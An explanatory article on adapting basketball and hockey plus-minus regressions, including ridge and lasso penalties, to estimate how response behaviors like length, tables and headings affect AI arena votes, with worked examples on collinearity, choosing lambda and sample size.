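# Crediting response behaviors for AI arena wins with plus-minus ratings from sports

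## How arena votes and plus-minus ratings work

An AI arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The company Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, runs one such site and uses the votes to produce public rankings of models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and then picks a new anonymous pair. Votes from people who already know the names do not count toward the rankings.

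The same votes might also show what people reward in a response, but this is hard to tell from a single comparison, or battle. Suppose a visitor asks which of three used cars to buy. Response A is 420 words long, opens by praising the question and puts prices and mileages in a table. Response B is 180 words of plain prose. The visitor votes for A. The length, the table or the compliment could have earned the win, but A may also have given better advice and won in spite of the compliment.

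A behavior is a property of a single response that someone can count or label, such as its length, tables or compliments. Every response combines several behaviors, and the visitor votes on the response as a whole.

Basketball and hockey analysts face the same problem with players. A basketball team has five players on the court at a time, and the scoreboard shows only the team's result, but the club wants to know how much each player contributed. Analysts estimate this with a regression called adjusted plus-minus. Whether that method can also credit behaviors for arena wins depends first on how similar the two problems are.

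### Strengths from votes

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model. Each AI model has one number, its strength s, and the chance P that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = s(A) − s(B)

The left side is the log-odds of a win for A. Solving for P gives P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))). If A's strength exceeds B's by 0.4, P = 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%. Doubling the gap to 0.8 raises the chance to 69%. Adding five to every model's strength doesn't change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between two strengths.

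The idea predates computers. *CoArena* (2026), a paper on rating AI agents that operate computers, traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess tournaments and to Bradley and Terry, who developed it independently.

In practice, the strengths come from a logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes a table with a row for each battle and a column for each AI model. Each row holds +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. Software searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This can fail when data are thin. For example, a model that has won all its battles has no finite best estimate, because a higher strength would always fit its record slightly better. *CoArena*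 gives Ford's general condition for finite estimates, which is that a chain of wins and a chain of losses must link every competitor to every other.

### Raw plus-minus

A basketball player's raw plus-minus is the number of points his team scored while he was on the court, minus the number it conceded. *Augmenting Adjusted Plus-Minus in Soccer with FIFA Ratings* dates the statistic to the 1950s. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to judge what a rebound or a pass is worth, but it also rewards players for having good teammates.

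The course notes *Lecture 4* use the 2024–25 season of the National Basketball Association (NBA) as an example. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, the league's most valuable player, had the highest plus-minus, at +888. His Oklahoma City teammate Luguentz Dort, a defensive specialist, was second at +561, and another teammate, Isaiah Joe, who mostly came off the bench, was third. LeBron James finished at −88. Few people would conclude that Joe was the third-best player in the league or that James made his team worse.

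Raw plus-minus is most unfair to a good player on a bad team. An article on the statistics site 82games discusses how much of the Minnesota team's decline was due to its star, Kevin Garnett, and how much was due to his teammates. According to the article, at least three people independently worked out a method for answering such questions in the early 2000s.

### Adjusting for teammates and opponents

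One of the three was the economist Dan Rosenbaum. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, cut each game into stints, stretches of play with no substitutions. A season gave him more than 60,000 of them. He then regressed the score margin of each stint on the players who took part:

margin = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + error

The margin is the home team's points minus the visitors', per 100 possessions. Each x is +1 if that player was on the court for the home team, −1 if he was on the court for the visitors and 0 if he was not playing. The constant β₀ accounts for home advantage. A player's β is his adjusted plus-minus. The difference between two players' βs is the expected change in margin when one replaces the other and the remaining nine players stay the same.

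An invented two-a-side game shows the adjustment at work. Five players rotate through six stints of equal length, and home advantage is zero.

| Stint | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +5 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +5 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +5 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +5 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +5 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +5 |

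Statisticians call such a grid of entries a design matrix. Ana's side wins every stint by five points, whoever her partner is. Raw plus-minus gives Ana +30, Ben 0, and Cal, Dee and Eli −10 each. All four of the others faced Ana three times, but Ben also partnered her three times while Cal, Dee and Eli partnered her only once each, which is why Ben's total is higher than theirs. The regression accounts for each player's partners and opponents. With the average player set to zero, it rates Ana at +4 and the other four at −1 each, which reproduces all six margins exactly.

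Cauchois (2019), in *Week 5*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, writes the link between the two statistics as one equation per player:

raw plus-minus of i = Nᵢβᵢ + Σ (stints with j) βⱼ − Σ (stints against k) βₖ

Here Nᵢ is the number of stints that player i played. Raw plus-minus therefore mixes a player's own rating with the ratings of everyone he played with or against, in proportion to how many stints they shared. Solving all these equations together gives each player's adjusted plus-minus.

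On real data, the adjustment changes players' rankings a lot. In *Lecture 4*, Dort drops from second place to a rating of 1.9 points per 100 possessions, compared with 10.3 for Gilgeous-Alexander. But the new top three are Tobias Harris, Mouhamed Gueye and Devin Carter, all rated above 16, which is hardly more believable than the raw list. Rosenbaum's 2004 ratings had the same problem. Garnett ranked first at 19.3 points above the average player, which fits his reputation, but several little-used players also made the top 20 on very uncertain estimates, and Rosenbaum called the ratings "quite noisy".

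Much of the noise comes from collinearity. When certain players are nearly always on the court together, the data contain too little information to separate their contributions. *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* (Terner and Franks, 2020) identifies this as the method's major challenge.

### The ridge penalty

The improvement that stuck came from Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*. Ordinary least squares picks the ratings that bring the squared prediction errors to a minimum. Sill added a cost for large ratings, known as a ridge penalty:

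minimize Σᵢ nᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

In the first sum, yᵢ is the margin of stint i, nᵢ is its number of possessions, xᵢ is its row of the design matrix, and xᵢ·β is the predicted margin. The second sum adds all the players' squared ratings, and λ sets its weight. At λ = 0 the formula is plain adjusted plus-minus. As λ grows, all ratings move toward zero, so a rating stays far from average only when consistent evidence over many possessions supports it. This method is called regularized adjusted plus-minus, or RAPM.

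When every stint has equal weight, the solution is β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the design matrix, Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix. Without the λ term, least squares has infinitely many equally good solutions, because each row of a basketball matrix has five +1s and five −1s, so adding the same number to every player's rating leaves every prediction unchanged. Rosenbaum avoided this by pooling everyone who had played fewer than 250 minutes into a single reference player. *Lecture 5*, the follow-up notes, points out that any λ above zero makes the solution unique, so pooling is unnecessary.

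In the two-a-side game, λ = 6 gives Ana a rating of 2.2, Ben −0.3 and the other three players −0.6 each. All the ratings are closer to zero than before. Ben has also regained a little of the credit he lost under plain regression, which suggests that the penalty affects how players share credit as well as how large the ratings are.

Sill chose λ by repeatedly fitting the model on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. He settled on 2,000 for one season of data and 3,000 for three, and reported that the model better predicted games not used to fit it. A ridge penalty is equivalent to assuming, before looking at the data, that players' ratings follow a bell curve centered on zero, and λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of that curve. Sill's values imply a standard deviation of about three points, so that roughly 95% of players lie within six points of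 average. Basketball followers would find that reasonable, but nobody has a comparable intuition about how much a table in a response should matter to a reader.

For the 2024–25 season, *Lecture 5* shows that the penalty cuts Harris's rating from 17.0 to 3.2 and puts Gilgeous-Alexander first, at 3.6. The penalized ratings are no longer plain estimates of points added. Cauchois warns that both the ratings and their order can change with λ, so anyone who publishes such ratings should also publish λ.

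### From margins to votes

An arena vote has two possible outcomes, unlike a basketball scoring margin, so a hockey model that predicts which team scored a goal is a closer match. *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression* (Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy, 2012) models which team scored each of 18,154 goals from four National Hockey League seasons. The log-odds that the home team scored are the home team's effect minus the visiting team's effect, plus the ratings of the home players on the ice, minus the ratings of the visiting players. Because the model includes team effects, a player's rating measures what he adds beyond the general quality of his team.

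Gramacy and his coauthors put a ridge penalty on the team effects. For the 1,467 players, they preferred a lasso penalty, which is based on absolute values instead of squares and sets many ratings to exactly zero. *Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus Models for Evaluating and Scouting Football (Soccer) Players* (2024) describes a ridge version for yes-or-no outcomes in soccer.

Carrying this over to an arena takes one substitution per term.

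| In sport | In an arena |
|---|---|
| Stint (or goal) | Battle |
| Lineup | Response |
| Player | Behavior |
| +1, −1 or 0 for a player | Behavior difference: amount in A minus amount in B |
| Score margin (or scoring team) | Vote |
| Team effect | Model effect: the AI model's overall strength |
| Home advantage | Any advantage of being shown on the left |

Leaving aside the left-hand advantage, the regression becomes

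log( p / (1 − p) ) = s(A) − s(B) + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ

where p is the chance that response A wins, s(A) and s(B) are the effects of the models that wrote the two responses, and each d is a behavior difference. Each β is a behavior rating: the change in the log-odds of winning per unit of difference, with the other terms held fixed. Without the β terms this is the Bradley–Terry model. Without the s terms it is plus-minus for a yes-or-no outcome. Writing y = 1 for a vote for A and y = 0 for a vote for B, the fitting rule with a ridge penalty is

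minimize −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ ( Σ s² + Σ β² )

The first sum is over battles and is small when the rating model assigns high probability to the votes people cast. An analyst can also use separate λs for the model effects and the behavior ratings.

The first row of the matrix below shows the used-car battle, and the next two rows show invented battles. K, L and M are AI models.

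| Battle | K | L | M | Length (hundreds of words) | Table | Compliment | Vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2.4 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose K and L are equally strong, and that the ratings are 0.10 per hundred words, 0.20 for a table and −0.04 for a compliment. The log-odds in the first battle are then 0.24 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.40, and A wins about 60% of the time. Ratings of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.23 would also add up to 0.40. The used-car vote therefore fits both sets of ratings equally well, although the compliment hurts A under the first set and contributes more than half of the sum under the second. Battles in which the two responses differ only in a table can help distinguish the two sets, because the first predicts a 55% win rate for the response with the table and the second predicts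 51%. The regression depends on battles in which responses differ in some behaviors but not others, just as the basketball version depends on substitutions.

Arena already does part of this routinely. Its style control adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression. The company, then called LMArena, publicly released the code as Arena-Rank, with worked examples that include professional basketball seasons.

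### Rating the parts of a competitor

In 2024 Arena's own researchers came closer still to plus-minus. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, dealt with competitors that consist of several parts, or "subsystems". Their Extended Bradley–Terry model gives every part its own strength:

P(B beats A) = σ(x·θ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The vector θ lists the strengths of all the parts, and x holds +1 for each part of B, −1 for each part of A and 0 for parts that neither competitor uses. This applies Rosenbaum's coding of players to a model for votes. When each competitor has a single part, the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry.

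The fitting rule also includes a penalty, λ‖θ‖ₚ, to limit overfitting and guarantee a unique solution. With p = 1, this is the lasso penalty. With p = 2, it is the length of the vector θ, whereas ridge regression uses the squared length. Except when every strength is zero, the length and squared-length penalties yield the same set of possible solutions, with λ on a different scale. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe an online version that updates the strengths after each vote. The strengths never settle on final values, so this version can follow a changing population of competitors.

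Extended Bradley–Terry was mainly used in the Agent Arena of 2024, where people compared AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Agent Arena*, Yekollu, Bohra and colleagues treat an agent as a language model, a framework that organizes its steps, and a set of tools. An agent that summarizes earnings reports might combine the model GPT-4o, the framework LangChain and a PDF reader. Votes between whole agents produced rankings of both the agents and their models, frameworks and tools. A framework that appears in many agents with different models is like a player who changes teammates, which makes Extended Bradley–Terry the closest existing method to plus-minus in AI evaluation. Statisticians are still working on the general problem, and *On rankings in multiplayer games* (2026) extends Bradley–Terry to teams whose members change from game to game, such as tennis doubles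 pairs.

Components differ from behaviors in a way that matters for credit, because a platform can assign them at random. An agent's framework is chosen before the agent starts work, whereas a table or a compliment appears only in the finished response. The current Agent Arena, a separate project that Arena launched in 2026, has dropped pairwise votes. It picks each session's components at random and estimates how each choice affects signals such as whether the user marked the task a success. Its first leaderboard covers only the main model that directs each agent.

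### Where the mapping is loose

A vote carries less information than a score margin. *Luck is Hard to Beat* (2017), a study of prediction in sport, points out that a large gap in skill should produce a bigger score difference as well as a more likely win. A 12-point win is therefore stronger evidence of a skill gap than a one-point win. An arena records the same vote whether response A was slightly better or better in every way. Hockey analysts who work from goals lose similar information and need several seasons of data.

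Behaviors also come in degrees, while a player is either on the court or off it, so the analyst has to pick a scale for each behavior. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two responses, reasoning that 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) are nearly the same length while 20 and 40 are not. This gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. The choice of unit also changes how strongly a ridge penalty affects a rating. A rating of 0.10 per hundred words equals 0.001 per word, and its square is 10,000 times smaller, so counting single words nearly exempts length from the penalty. Plus-minus for athletes avoids this problem because every player has the same unit.

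Ratings are in one respect easier to interpret in the arena than in basketball. A basketball team always fields five players, so, as *Lecture 4* observes, a single player's coefficient taken literally describes a team that plays four against five. Only differences between players make sense. A response without a table is ordinary, so a table's rating has a natural zero. Unlike a player, a table can also appear on both sides. The difference in tables is then zero, and the battle provides no direct evidence about their effect.

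The analogy is weakest in how lineups are chosen. Terner and Franks note that coaches give more minutes to the players they value most, so basketball lineups aren't random either. But a coach chooses from a fixed roster and can use the same player against any opponent, whereas a model's behaviors depend on the prompt. A model is more likely to use a table when comparing three used cars than when writing a condolence letter. Both responses in a battle answer the same prompt, so the comparison controls for whatever makes a prompt hard for both models, but not for how the prompt affects which behaviors appear. Tables appear mostly where they suit the question, so their rating mostly reflects how they perform there. A high rating is little evidence that tables would help in condolence letters, because they rarely appear in them.

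## How ridge regression divides credit among behaviors that occur together

Behaviors depend on each other as well as on the prompt. A model that explains something with a worked example usually puts headings around it, so in most battles the response with more worked examples also has more headings. Votes on these battles show the combined value of the two behaviors but very little about the value of each. Henrik and Daniel Sedin, twin brothers who played hockey for Vancouver, are an extreme case of the same problem because they were almost always on the ice together. *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) notes that a regression will have difficulty telling them apart.

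A ridge penalty produces stable ratings for pairs of behaviors that occur together, but those ratings may be wrong. We can check them using an example where the correct ratings are known.

### Why ordinary estimates swing

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 battles, responses differ in two behaviors, worked examples and headings. To keep the algebra exact, the outcome is a numerical margin, as in basketball, with random noise of variance one. Both behavior differences are standardized to mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.95. One standard deviation more of worked examples raises the margin by 0.4, and the true effect of headings is 0.

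Ordinary least squares is right on average here, but any single set of battles can give a very different answer. The variance of the rating of behavior j is

variance = (1 / n) × 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

where n is the number of battles and Rⱼ² is the share of the variation in behavior j that the other behaviors predict. Statisticians call the second factor the variance inflation factor, or VIF. With two behaviors, R² is the squared correlation, 0.9025, and the VIF is 10.3. The standard error of each rating is therefore about 0.10, against 0.03 if the behaviors were uncorrelated.

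The errors in the two ratings also offset each other, so the data determine the total of the ratings more precisely than how it divides between the two behaviors. One set of battles might produce ratings of 0.5 for worked examples and −0.1 for headings, and another might produce 0.3 and 0.1, but the total is 0.4 both times. The standard error of the total is only 0.03, while the standard error of the difference between the ratings is 0.20.

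In Macdonald's hockey data, Pavel Datsyuk spent 90% of his power-play time with his Detroit teammate Nicklas Lidstrom. Without the ridge penalty, the regression rated Lidstrom's power-play offense near 4.0 goals per 60 minutes, which is implausibly high, and rated Datsyuk, an elite forward, below zero. Basketball has the same problem on a larger scale. Squared2020's *Deep Dive on Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus II* fits the regression without the penalty to about 34,000 stints from the 2017 NBA season and finds the variances too large for all the players, even after removing those with few minutes.

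### What the penalty does

The ridge penalty is easiest to understand through directions, which are combinations of behaviors. The example has two natural directions, a shared one in which both behaviors rise together and a contrast in which one rises while the other falls. Let d be the information in a direction, calculated by summing the squared behavior difference along it over all battles. Then d is 1,000 × (1 + 0.95) = 1,950 for the shared direction and 1,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 50 for the contrast.

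Ridge regression keeps the fraction d / (d + λ) of the effect in each direction. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, writes this as d²/(d² + λ), because its d is the square root of the one used here. With λ = 100, the expected results are:

sum of the ratings = 0.4 × 1,950 / 2,050 = 0.380

difference of the ratings = 0.4 × 50 / 150 = 0.133

Worked examples get half the sum plus half the difference, which is 0.26, and headings get half the sum minus half the difference, which is 0.12. Ridge regression keeps 95% of the pair's combined effect but only a third of the difference between the two effects, so headings get about a third of the credit even though they have no effect.

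A penalty of 100 has the same effect as adding 200 imaginary battles to the data, all ending with a margin of zero. In 100 of them, only worked examples differ, by one standard deviation. In the other 100, only headings differ, by the same amount. *Elliptical Insights* (2013), which calls ridge regression a "popular (if questionable)" answer to collinearity, traces this interpretation to Marquardt's 1970 work. The real battles provide little evidence about how the behaviors perform separately, so the imaginary ones strongly influence how ridge regression divides credit between them.

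In exchange, the ratings become much steadier, with the standard error of each falling from 0.10 to 0.04. But this makes the mistake look more certain, because the headings' rating of 0.12 is now more than three standard errors above zero. An analyst who read it as an ordinary estimate would conclude that headings help.

The same pull brought the two Detroit players' ratings closer together. At the λ Macdonald chose, Lidstrom's power-play rating was 1.37 and Datsyuk's was 0.77. Macdonald considered this an improvement because it fit what hockey followers already believed about Datsyuk. Response behaviors have no such reputations, so their ratings can't be checked this way.

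The algebra holds approximately for votes. Each vote carries at most a quarter as much information as a margin with unit noise, so ridge regression shrinks poorly observed contrasts even more at the same penalty strength.

### Behaviors that never appear apart

In the example, more battles would eventually correct the split. With 100,000 battles and the same λ, the headings' expected rating falls to 0.004. More battles would not correct the split if the correlation were exactly 1, meaning that every difference in worked examples came with an equal difference in headings.

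When two behaviors always occur together, least squares has no unique answer. Ratings of 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 1.0 and −0.6 all predict every battle equally well. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared ratings, which is 0.16 for 0.4 and 0 but only 0.08 for 0.2 and 0.2, so it gives the behaviors equal ratings. The penalty also shrinks both ratings, to 0.19 with 1,000 battles and λ = 100, but they approach 0.20 as battles accumulate.

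Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017) state in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* that each of k identical predictors gets 1/k of the rating that one alone would get. This is approximately true. Worked examples alone would get 0.36, whereas the two identical columns share a total of 0.38. Splitting an effect across duplicates reduces the sum of squared ratings, which weakens the penalty on the total. Entering one behavior under several near-identical labels therefore shrinks its total rating less than the ratings of other behaviors.

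The equal split comes from the bell curve that ridge regression assumes for the ratings, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior. With unit noise, λ = 100 gives this prior a standard deviation of 0.1, so the difference between two ratings starts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.14. Battles contain no information about the difference between inseparable behaviors, so even after a million battles, the analyst's belief about it is unchanged.

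Published error bars can hide this. A bootstrap, which refits the ratings on random resamples of the battles, gives each behavior a standard error of 0.015, because the two columns are identical in every resample. The Bayesian standard deviation is larger, at 0.07, but the 95% Bayesian interval, from 0.05 to 0.33, still misses both true values because the assumed prior makes an effect of 0.4 nearly impossible.

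In *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, Jacobs (2026) gives a related warning about basketball ratings reconstructed from old game videos. Players with few recorded possessions all have intervals of roughly −5.7 to +5.7, which reflect the prior and provide no information about the individual. Players who always appear with the same teammates can be hard to rate even with many possessions.

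### The case for equal ratings

Kharrat and colleagues regard the equal split as an advantage. They call it intuitively correct to treat the contributions of two central defenders who play nearly every minute of a soccer season together as identical and give them the same rating.

A reasonable argument for equal shares is that they have the lowest expected squared error when there is no reason to favor either behavior. This holds even for someone certain that only one of them has an effect. If the true effects are 0.4 and 0, giving each behavior 0.2 produces squared errors that add up to 0.08. Giving all 0.4 to one at random produces 0 half the time and 0.32 the other half, or 0.16 on average. Equal shares also predict well as long as the two behaviors keep occurring together. A response with one standard deviation more of both has a true advantage of 0.40, and the ridge ratings predict 0.38.

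The ratings give wrong predictions when a response drops only one of the two behaviors. They predict a loss of 0.19 from dropping either the headings or the worked examples, but the actual loss is zero for the headings and 0.40 for the worked examples. A developer who relied on the ratings to shorten responses would see no reason to cut the headings first.

Clubs face the same difficulty. Kharrat and colleagues introduce their ratings as a help with recruitment and retention, but signing only one of two defenders breaks up the partnership that made their ratings equal. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (Zhou and Guan, 2026) treats this as a general gap between ratings and decisions, since a plus-minus coefficient may summarize how a player did alongside his actual teammates but be a poor guide to how he would do in a new role. Most uses of behavior ratings involve adding or removing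 one behavior, so equal shares are a poor default for them. Equal shares reflect ignorance about which behavior deserves the credit, but readers will easily mistake them for a finding that both behaviors help.

### Lasso, informative priors and groups

The lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients, tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and set the others to zero. This suits the example, where only one behavior works. If the analyst gradually relaxes the penalty, worked examples will enter the model before headings in about 98% of samples of 1,000 battles. But if each behavior had a true effect of 0.2, either would be equally likely to enter first, and the published list could show one as useful and the other as worthless. If the behaviors are inseparable, the lasso can't choose between 0.4 + 0 and 0.2 + 0.2, because both have the same penalty, so the answer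 depends on details of the software, such as the order of the columns.

*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) describes two penalties that combine the ridge and lasso approaches. The elastic net adds the ridge and lasso penalties and handles correlated variables better than the lasso alone, while the group lasso keeps or drops whole predefined groups of variables. *Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus Models for Evaluating and Scouting Football (Soccer) Players* compares ridge with three lasso variants on Spanish league data, grouping players by position. The group lasso predicted the 100 test matches best, with ridge close behind. The exclusive lasso, which keeps only a few players from each group, came third. Methods that credit individuals very differently can therefore predict matches about equally well.

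An informative prior can give different ratings to players who always appear together. *Augmenting Adjusted Plus-Minus in Soccer with FIFA Ratings* shrinks each player toward a value based on his rating in the FIFA video game, which draws on the judgments of more than 9,000 scouts, coaches and season-ticket holders. The paper reports that combining the two sources predicted better than either alone in three English seasons. But the difference between inseparable players still comes entirely from the prior, so the player with the higher video-game rating gets more credit. Suppose an analyst expects a coefficient of 0.30 for worked examples and 0.05 for headings, and the two always appear together. After 1,000 battles, the estimates are 0.32 and 0.07. The difference is still 0.25, and an analyst with the opposite expectations would get the opposite ranking.

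Such a prior is therefore only as reliable as its source. Controlled experiments that change one behavior at a time could supply a sound one. The prior in *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (2021) would be worse for behaviors. It assumes that a soccer player resembles his most common teammates more than the average player. Clubs tend to collect players of similar quality, but there is no comparable reason to expect headings to be worth as much as the examples below them, and this prior would pull their ratings even closer together.

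Analysts can also rate the behaviors as one unit instead of dividing the credit. In the example, the combined rating for one standard deviation more of both behaviors is 0.40, with a standard error of 0.03. This rating is useful for someone deciding whether to adopt or drop both behaviors together.

Giving every combination of behaviors its own rating isn't practical, because twenty behaviors that are each present or absent can combine in more than a million ways. Basketball has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (Petridis and Pelechrinis, 2026) reports that an NBA team uses more than 600 lineups in a season, averaging about 25 to 30 possessions each. L-RAPM rates whole lineups but shrinks each rating toward the sum of the players' individual ratings. It improves most on raw lineup ratings where data are scarce. For lineups with no earlier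 data, it cut prediction error by about 5% compared with assuming a league-average result. For a response with headings and no worked examples, however, the method would still start from the individual rating of headings, which includes credit that headings didn't earn.

Rare behaviors may also be worth grouping. *Dummy RAPM* (Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) examines the practice of deleting little-used players' columns, which can shift those players' effects to the remaining players who tended to appear with them. Replacing the deleted columns with indicators of how many such players each side had on the court lowered the average error in predicted game margins from 12.897 to 12.856 points, with improvements in 13 of 16 seasons. An arena analyst could likewise count a response's rare behaviors instead of ignoring them.

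### Choosing λ

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, as Sill did, picking the value whose ratings best predict data left out of the fit. The table shows what cross-validation can and cannot detect in the example with a correlation of 0.95. The last column is the expected squared error on a new battle from the same population, of which 1 is noise that no rating could predict.

| λ | Worked examples (true 0.4) | Headings (true 0) | Headings' share of credit | Standard error | Prediction error |
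|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.10 | 1.0020 |
| 12.5 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 10% | 0.08 | 1.0018 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 32% | 0.04 | 1.0032 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 46% | 0.01 | 1.0220 |

Predictions are best at λ = 12.5, but raising λ to 100 increases the error by just over 0.1% while more than tripling the headings' share of the credit. The behaviors are as correlated in new battles as in the old ones, so the difference between them makes up only 2.5% of the variation in the data, and errors in dividing the credit hardly affect the predictions.

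An analyst could easily end up with λ = 100, because one λ usually covers dozens of behaviors, and the Bayesian formula gives 100 if most of their effects are around 0.1. The FIFA study got the same value by setting the spread of player ability at 0.1 and the noise at 1. If a few behaviors have much larger effects than the rest, they will then lose some of their credit to the behaviors that occur with them.

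Squared2020 found that cross-validation error on real data barely changed with λ. It chose a λ of roughly 1,000 by looking for where the error curve leveled off, a procedure it calls "entirely subjective". *Regularized Regression*, a set of lecture notes on sports analytics, describes the alternative of estimating the spread of the ratings from the data and deriving λ from it. This gives λ a clearer meaning, but a single spread for all behaviors contains no information on how a particular pair should share its credit.

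Macdonald considered four methods for choosing λ, including generalized cross-validation and the variance inflation factor (VIF), which had to be below 10, and used the highest value they suggested. In the two-behavior example, λ = 100 cuts the VIF from 10.3 to 1.3 but also moves a third of the credit to headings. A low VIF after ridge regression shows that a similar dataset would produce similar ratings, but it isn't evidence that the ratings are correct.

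### How scaling changes the split

The units an analyst chooses affect how behaviors share credit as well as how far their ratings shrink. Ridge regression divides credit among inseparable behaviors in proportion to the variances of their columns. If the analyst doubles every entry in the headings column, its variance becomes four times that of the worked examples column, and headings get 80% of the credit once their rating is converted back to the original unit.

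Standardizing removes this dependence on units. *Ridge, lasso, and elastic-net estimations of the modified Poisson and least-squares regressions* (2024) describes it as the usual practice, and Macdonald follows it. Watts and colleagues do not standardize, so they caution that the ratio between their two penalties, 2.2, doesn't measure how much more one set of coefficients shrinks than the other.

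Standardizing also assumes that a single occurrence of a rare behavior could plausibly matter more than one of a common behavior. Suppose one behavior appears in half of all responses and another in 2%, independently in the two responses of a battle. Their behavior differences have standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.20, so an equal penalty per standard deviation implies that one occurrence of the rare behavior could plausibly matter about 3.6 times as much. That may be sensible for refusals, but it's harder to defend for an unusual emoji.

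Exempting the behavior of interest from the penalty and shrinking only the others makes the problem worse in the example. If λ = 100 applies to worked examples alone, headings get an expected rating of 0.19 instead of 0.12, because they get credit for the effect that the penalty removes from worked examples. *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) calls this "regularization-induced confounding" and proposes fitting a second regression at the same time so that the penalties can be set without this side effect. *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference* (2025) analyzes the same setup and concludes that no shrinkage prior on the controls is likely to perform well in practice.

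### What to report with the ratings

A table of ridge ratings should include enough information for readers to see which ratings the data support. Besides λ, analysts should publish the scale of every behavior and any differences in penalty, because λ means little without them. For example, Macdonald used 0.5 for power plays, while Petridis and Pelechrinis used 4,000 for offense and 6,000 for defense on data in different units.

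For each pair or group of strongly correlated behaviors, the most direct evidence of how well the data can separate them is the number of battles in which one differs between the two responses and the other doesn't. The VIF from the unpenalized regression and the fraction d / (d + λ) for the contrast also measure this. In the example, the VIF is 10.3 and the fraction is one third, so most of the estimated difference between the behaviors comes from the penalty.

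Analysts should also show how the ratings change with λ, as Macdonald does in plots of individual players, and with the list of behaviors in the regression, so that readers can see when a rating depends heavily on these choices. Headings would have a rating of 0.38 if they were the only behavior in the regression. With worked examples included, their rating would be 0.00 without a penalty and 0.12 with one. Estimates for features in a data science arena also change when analysts enter the features jointly instead of separately.

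Analysts should report uncertainty for combinations of ratings as well as for single ratings, which requires the covariances between ratings. For the inseparable pair, the Bayesian standard deviation of the sum of the two ratings is 0.03, but ignoring the covariance would give 0.10. Analysts should also report the standard deviation of the difference between the two ratings alongside its value under the prior, because equal values mean that the battles provided no information about how to split credit between the two behaviors.

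The last check is to measure prediction error separately on held-out battles where some of the behaviors occur without the others. There may be few such battles, but only they test how the regression divided the credit.

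## How many votes a behavior rating needs

A dataset may have few battles that separate a behavior from the others it usually appears with, so analysts should check that it has enough of them before drawing strong conclusions from a rating. For a regression without a ridge penalty, they can make a rough check with a short calculation that needs only labeled responses and a guess at the size of the effect.

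### A formula for the number of battles

Let γ be a behavior's true rating. The standard error of its estimate is approximately

standard error = 1 / √( n × p(1 − p) × v × (1 − R²) )

where n is the number of battles, p is the chance that response A wins, v is the variance of the behavior difference, and R² is the share of that variance that the other terms in the regression predict. In an even battle p(1 − p) is 1/4, and the standard error becomes 2 / √( n × v × (1 − R²) ).

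A test at the 5% level counts a rating as different from zero when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around γ, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. To have an 80% chance of passing the test (80% power), γ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 31.4 / ( γ² × v × (1 − R²) )

where 31.4 is four times the square of 2.80. Cochran, Yuan and Rathouz (2025), in *General measures of effect size to calculate power and sample size*, develop a more general calculation for logistic and related regressions, and the formula above is the special case of one behavior and even battles.

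Because γ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many battles. For a behavior that is either present or absent and appears equally often on both sides, v is the share of battles in which exactly one response has it. If a behavior appears in 2% of responses, independently in A and B, that share is only about 4%. For a behavior measured by amount, such as length, v depends on the unit, but γ²v doesn't. If length differences have a standard deviation of 200 words, detecting a rating of 0.1 per hundred words takes only about 785 battles when nothing else predicts length.

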